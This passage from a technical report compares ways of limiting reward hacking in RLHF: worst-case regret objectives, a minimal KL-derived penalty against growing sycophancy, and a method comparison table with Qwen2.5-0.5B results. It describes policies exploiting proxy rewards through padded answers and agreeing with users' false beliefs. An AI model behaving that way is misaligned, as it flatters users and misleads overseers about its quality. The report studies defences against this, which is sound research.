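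Wang and colleagues reported a less favourable result in an independent comparison on a different model and dataset, where the best gold reward was 0.96 for this method and 1.20 for plain PPO. The method's usefulness may depend on how well the predictor recognises unfamiliar text. The method also can't correct errors within the training data. Preference datasets contain many padded and flattering answers, and these usually consist of ordinary tokens. Dai and colleagues assume a well-trained reward model and treat its learned biases as a separate problem.

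### Optimising for the worst plausible reward

Another approach treats the reward model as uncertain and trains a policy to do well under any plausible correction to it. AdvPO (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) estimates the uncertainty from the reward model's last layer and builds it into a worst-case objective. Wang and colleagues use a simple case to show that such methods can easily become too cautious.

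Suppose that the reward model's errors on one prompt, added up over all the possible responses, total at most $\delta$ points. For any policy, the worst case subtracts all $\delta$ points from the response that it produces most often. The best worst-case policy therefore maximises

$$\sum_i \pi_i R_i - \delta\,\max_i \pi_i$$

The penalty in this formula is the same whether the most frequent response is the best or the worst one, so it simply encourages the policy to spread its probability. Wang and colleagues minimise regret instead, which is the gap between the policy and the best policy for the same corrected reward. The worst case now adds $\delta$ points to a response that the policy neglects, and the objective becomes

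$$\sum_i \pi_i R_i - \max_i\,(R_i - \delta\,\pi_i)$$

This favours spreading probability only among high-scoring responses. In practice, the researchers add a small bonus to sampled responses that score well but are unlikely under the policy. They increase $\delta$ as the policy moves away from the reference, and use no KL penalty.

They tested the methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B with five random seeds. The table shows the highest gold reward each method reached, measured as improvement over the starting policy, and the KL divergence at that point.

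| Method | Highest gold reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| Behaviour-supported regularisation | 0.96 | 42.2 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32.5 |

Minimising regret did somewhat better than plain GRPO, while optimising the worst-case reward did worse. But the benchmark has no run with a tuned KL penalty, the usual remedy, so it doesn't show that minimising regret beats it. The researchers also used the gold model to choose the initial $\delta$ and tune other settings, whereas a developer who had such a model outside an experiment would probably train on it.

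Regret helps most when the proxy ranks responses correctly but exaggerates some of the differences. If the ranking is wrong, spreading probability among the top-ranked responses doesn't help. With $\delta = 1$, the exact solution for the four responses gives 55% to B and 45% to C, which are both padded answers.

### The smallest penalty that prevents growing sycophancy

Developers can also use the KL divergence to choose a feature penalty. Shapira and colleagues consider prompts in which the user states a false belief. Let $A = 1$ if a response agrees with it and $A = 0$ if not. They look for the policy that stays closest, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF policy while agreeing no more often than the reference policy does. The answer is unique, and training with the reward $R - \lambda^{*}(x)A$ produces it. In this report's notation,

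$$\lambda^{*}(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}, \qquad m_a(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R(x,y)/\beta} \mid x, A = a\big]$$

The formula follows from the reweighted reference. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, and the penalty multiplies them by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. The two factors cancel when $\lambda = \lambda^{*}$. The penalty is the same for all agreeing responses, so it doesn't change the relative probabilities among them or among the other responses.

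The penalty needed to hold a feature at its original level depends on $\beta$, not just on the average reward with and without the feature. Suppose that the reference policy agrees 30% of the time, that half of the agreeing responses score 3 and half score 0, and that every correction scores 2. Agreeing responses then average 1.5, less than corrections. Yet at $\beta = 0.5$ training would raise agreement to 61%, because the policy concentrates on the agreeing responses that score 3. Keeping agreement at 30% would take a penalty of 0.65. Above $\beta \approx 2.1$ no penalty is necessary. This kind of penalty therefore needs a new $\lambda$ whenever $\beta$ changes, unlike one that cancels a constant bias.

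Shapira and colleagues measured how often the problem arises by taking a set of factual questions that each included a mistaken suggestion from the user, and generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection then made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. Most of the prompts therefore don't need a penalty, although the researchers also derive a single $\lambda$ for all false-belief prompts, since estimating one for each would take a lot of computation.

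The paper that proposes this correction reports no policy trained with it. The correction requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know that the user is wrong. It also aims only to keep RLHF from increasing sycophancy, so if the reference policy already agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time, the corrected policy will too. A developer who wants less sycophancy needs a larger penalty and must accept a policy further from the ordinary RLHF result.

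### Choosing a combination

None of the general methods replaces a feature penalty when the developer can measure the feature, because each either keeps the reward's ranking or can leave a smooth, common bias such as length in place. But a feature penalty doesn't protect against exploits nobody has thought of, so combining it with a general method makes sense. A tuned KL penalty is the natural default with a learned reward. Gradient regularisation is the most promising alternative in experiments so far, though the evidence comes from models of at most three billion parameters.

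| Method | Information needed | Extra cost | Errors covered | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature penalty | A score for the feature and an estimate of its bias | Very low for counts and probes, higher for a model judge | The named feature | The wrong λ, or an exploit through another feature |
| KL penalty | A reference policy and a tuned β | One pass through the reference policy per response | Exploits that are rare under the reference policy | Slower improvement, and little effect on common features |
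| PAR | Reward scores for reference responses | One to ten extra responses per prompt | Extremely high scores | The reward's ranking stays biased |
| Gradient regularisation | A tuned strength γ | A second gradient per update | Narrow peaks in the reward | Smooth, widespread biases |
| Reference resets | A schedule for the resets | Many more training steps | Narrow peaks, indirectly | No fixed limit on drift |
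| Behaviour-supported regularisation | The reward model's training data | A reward model with a second output | Text unlike that data | Biases within that data |
| Worst-case regret | An estimate of the total reward error | Very low per step | Exaggerated differences between good responses | A reward that ranks responses wrongly |
| Minimal sycophancy penalty | An agreement detector and knowledge of which beliefs are false | Extra samples to estimate λ | Growth in sycophancy during training | The reference policy's own sycophancy remains |
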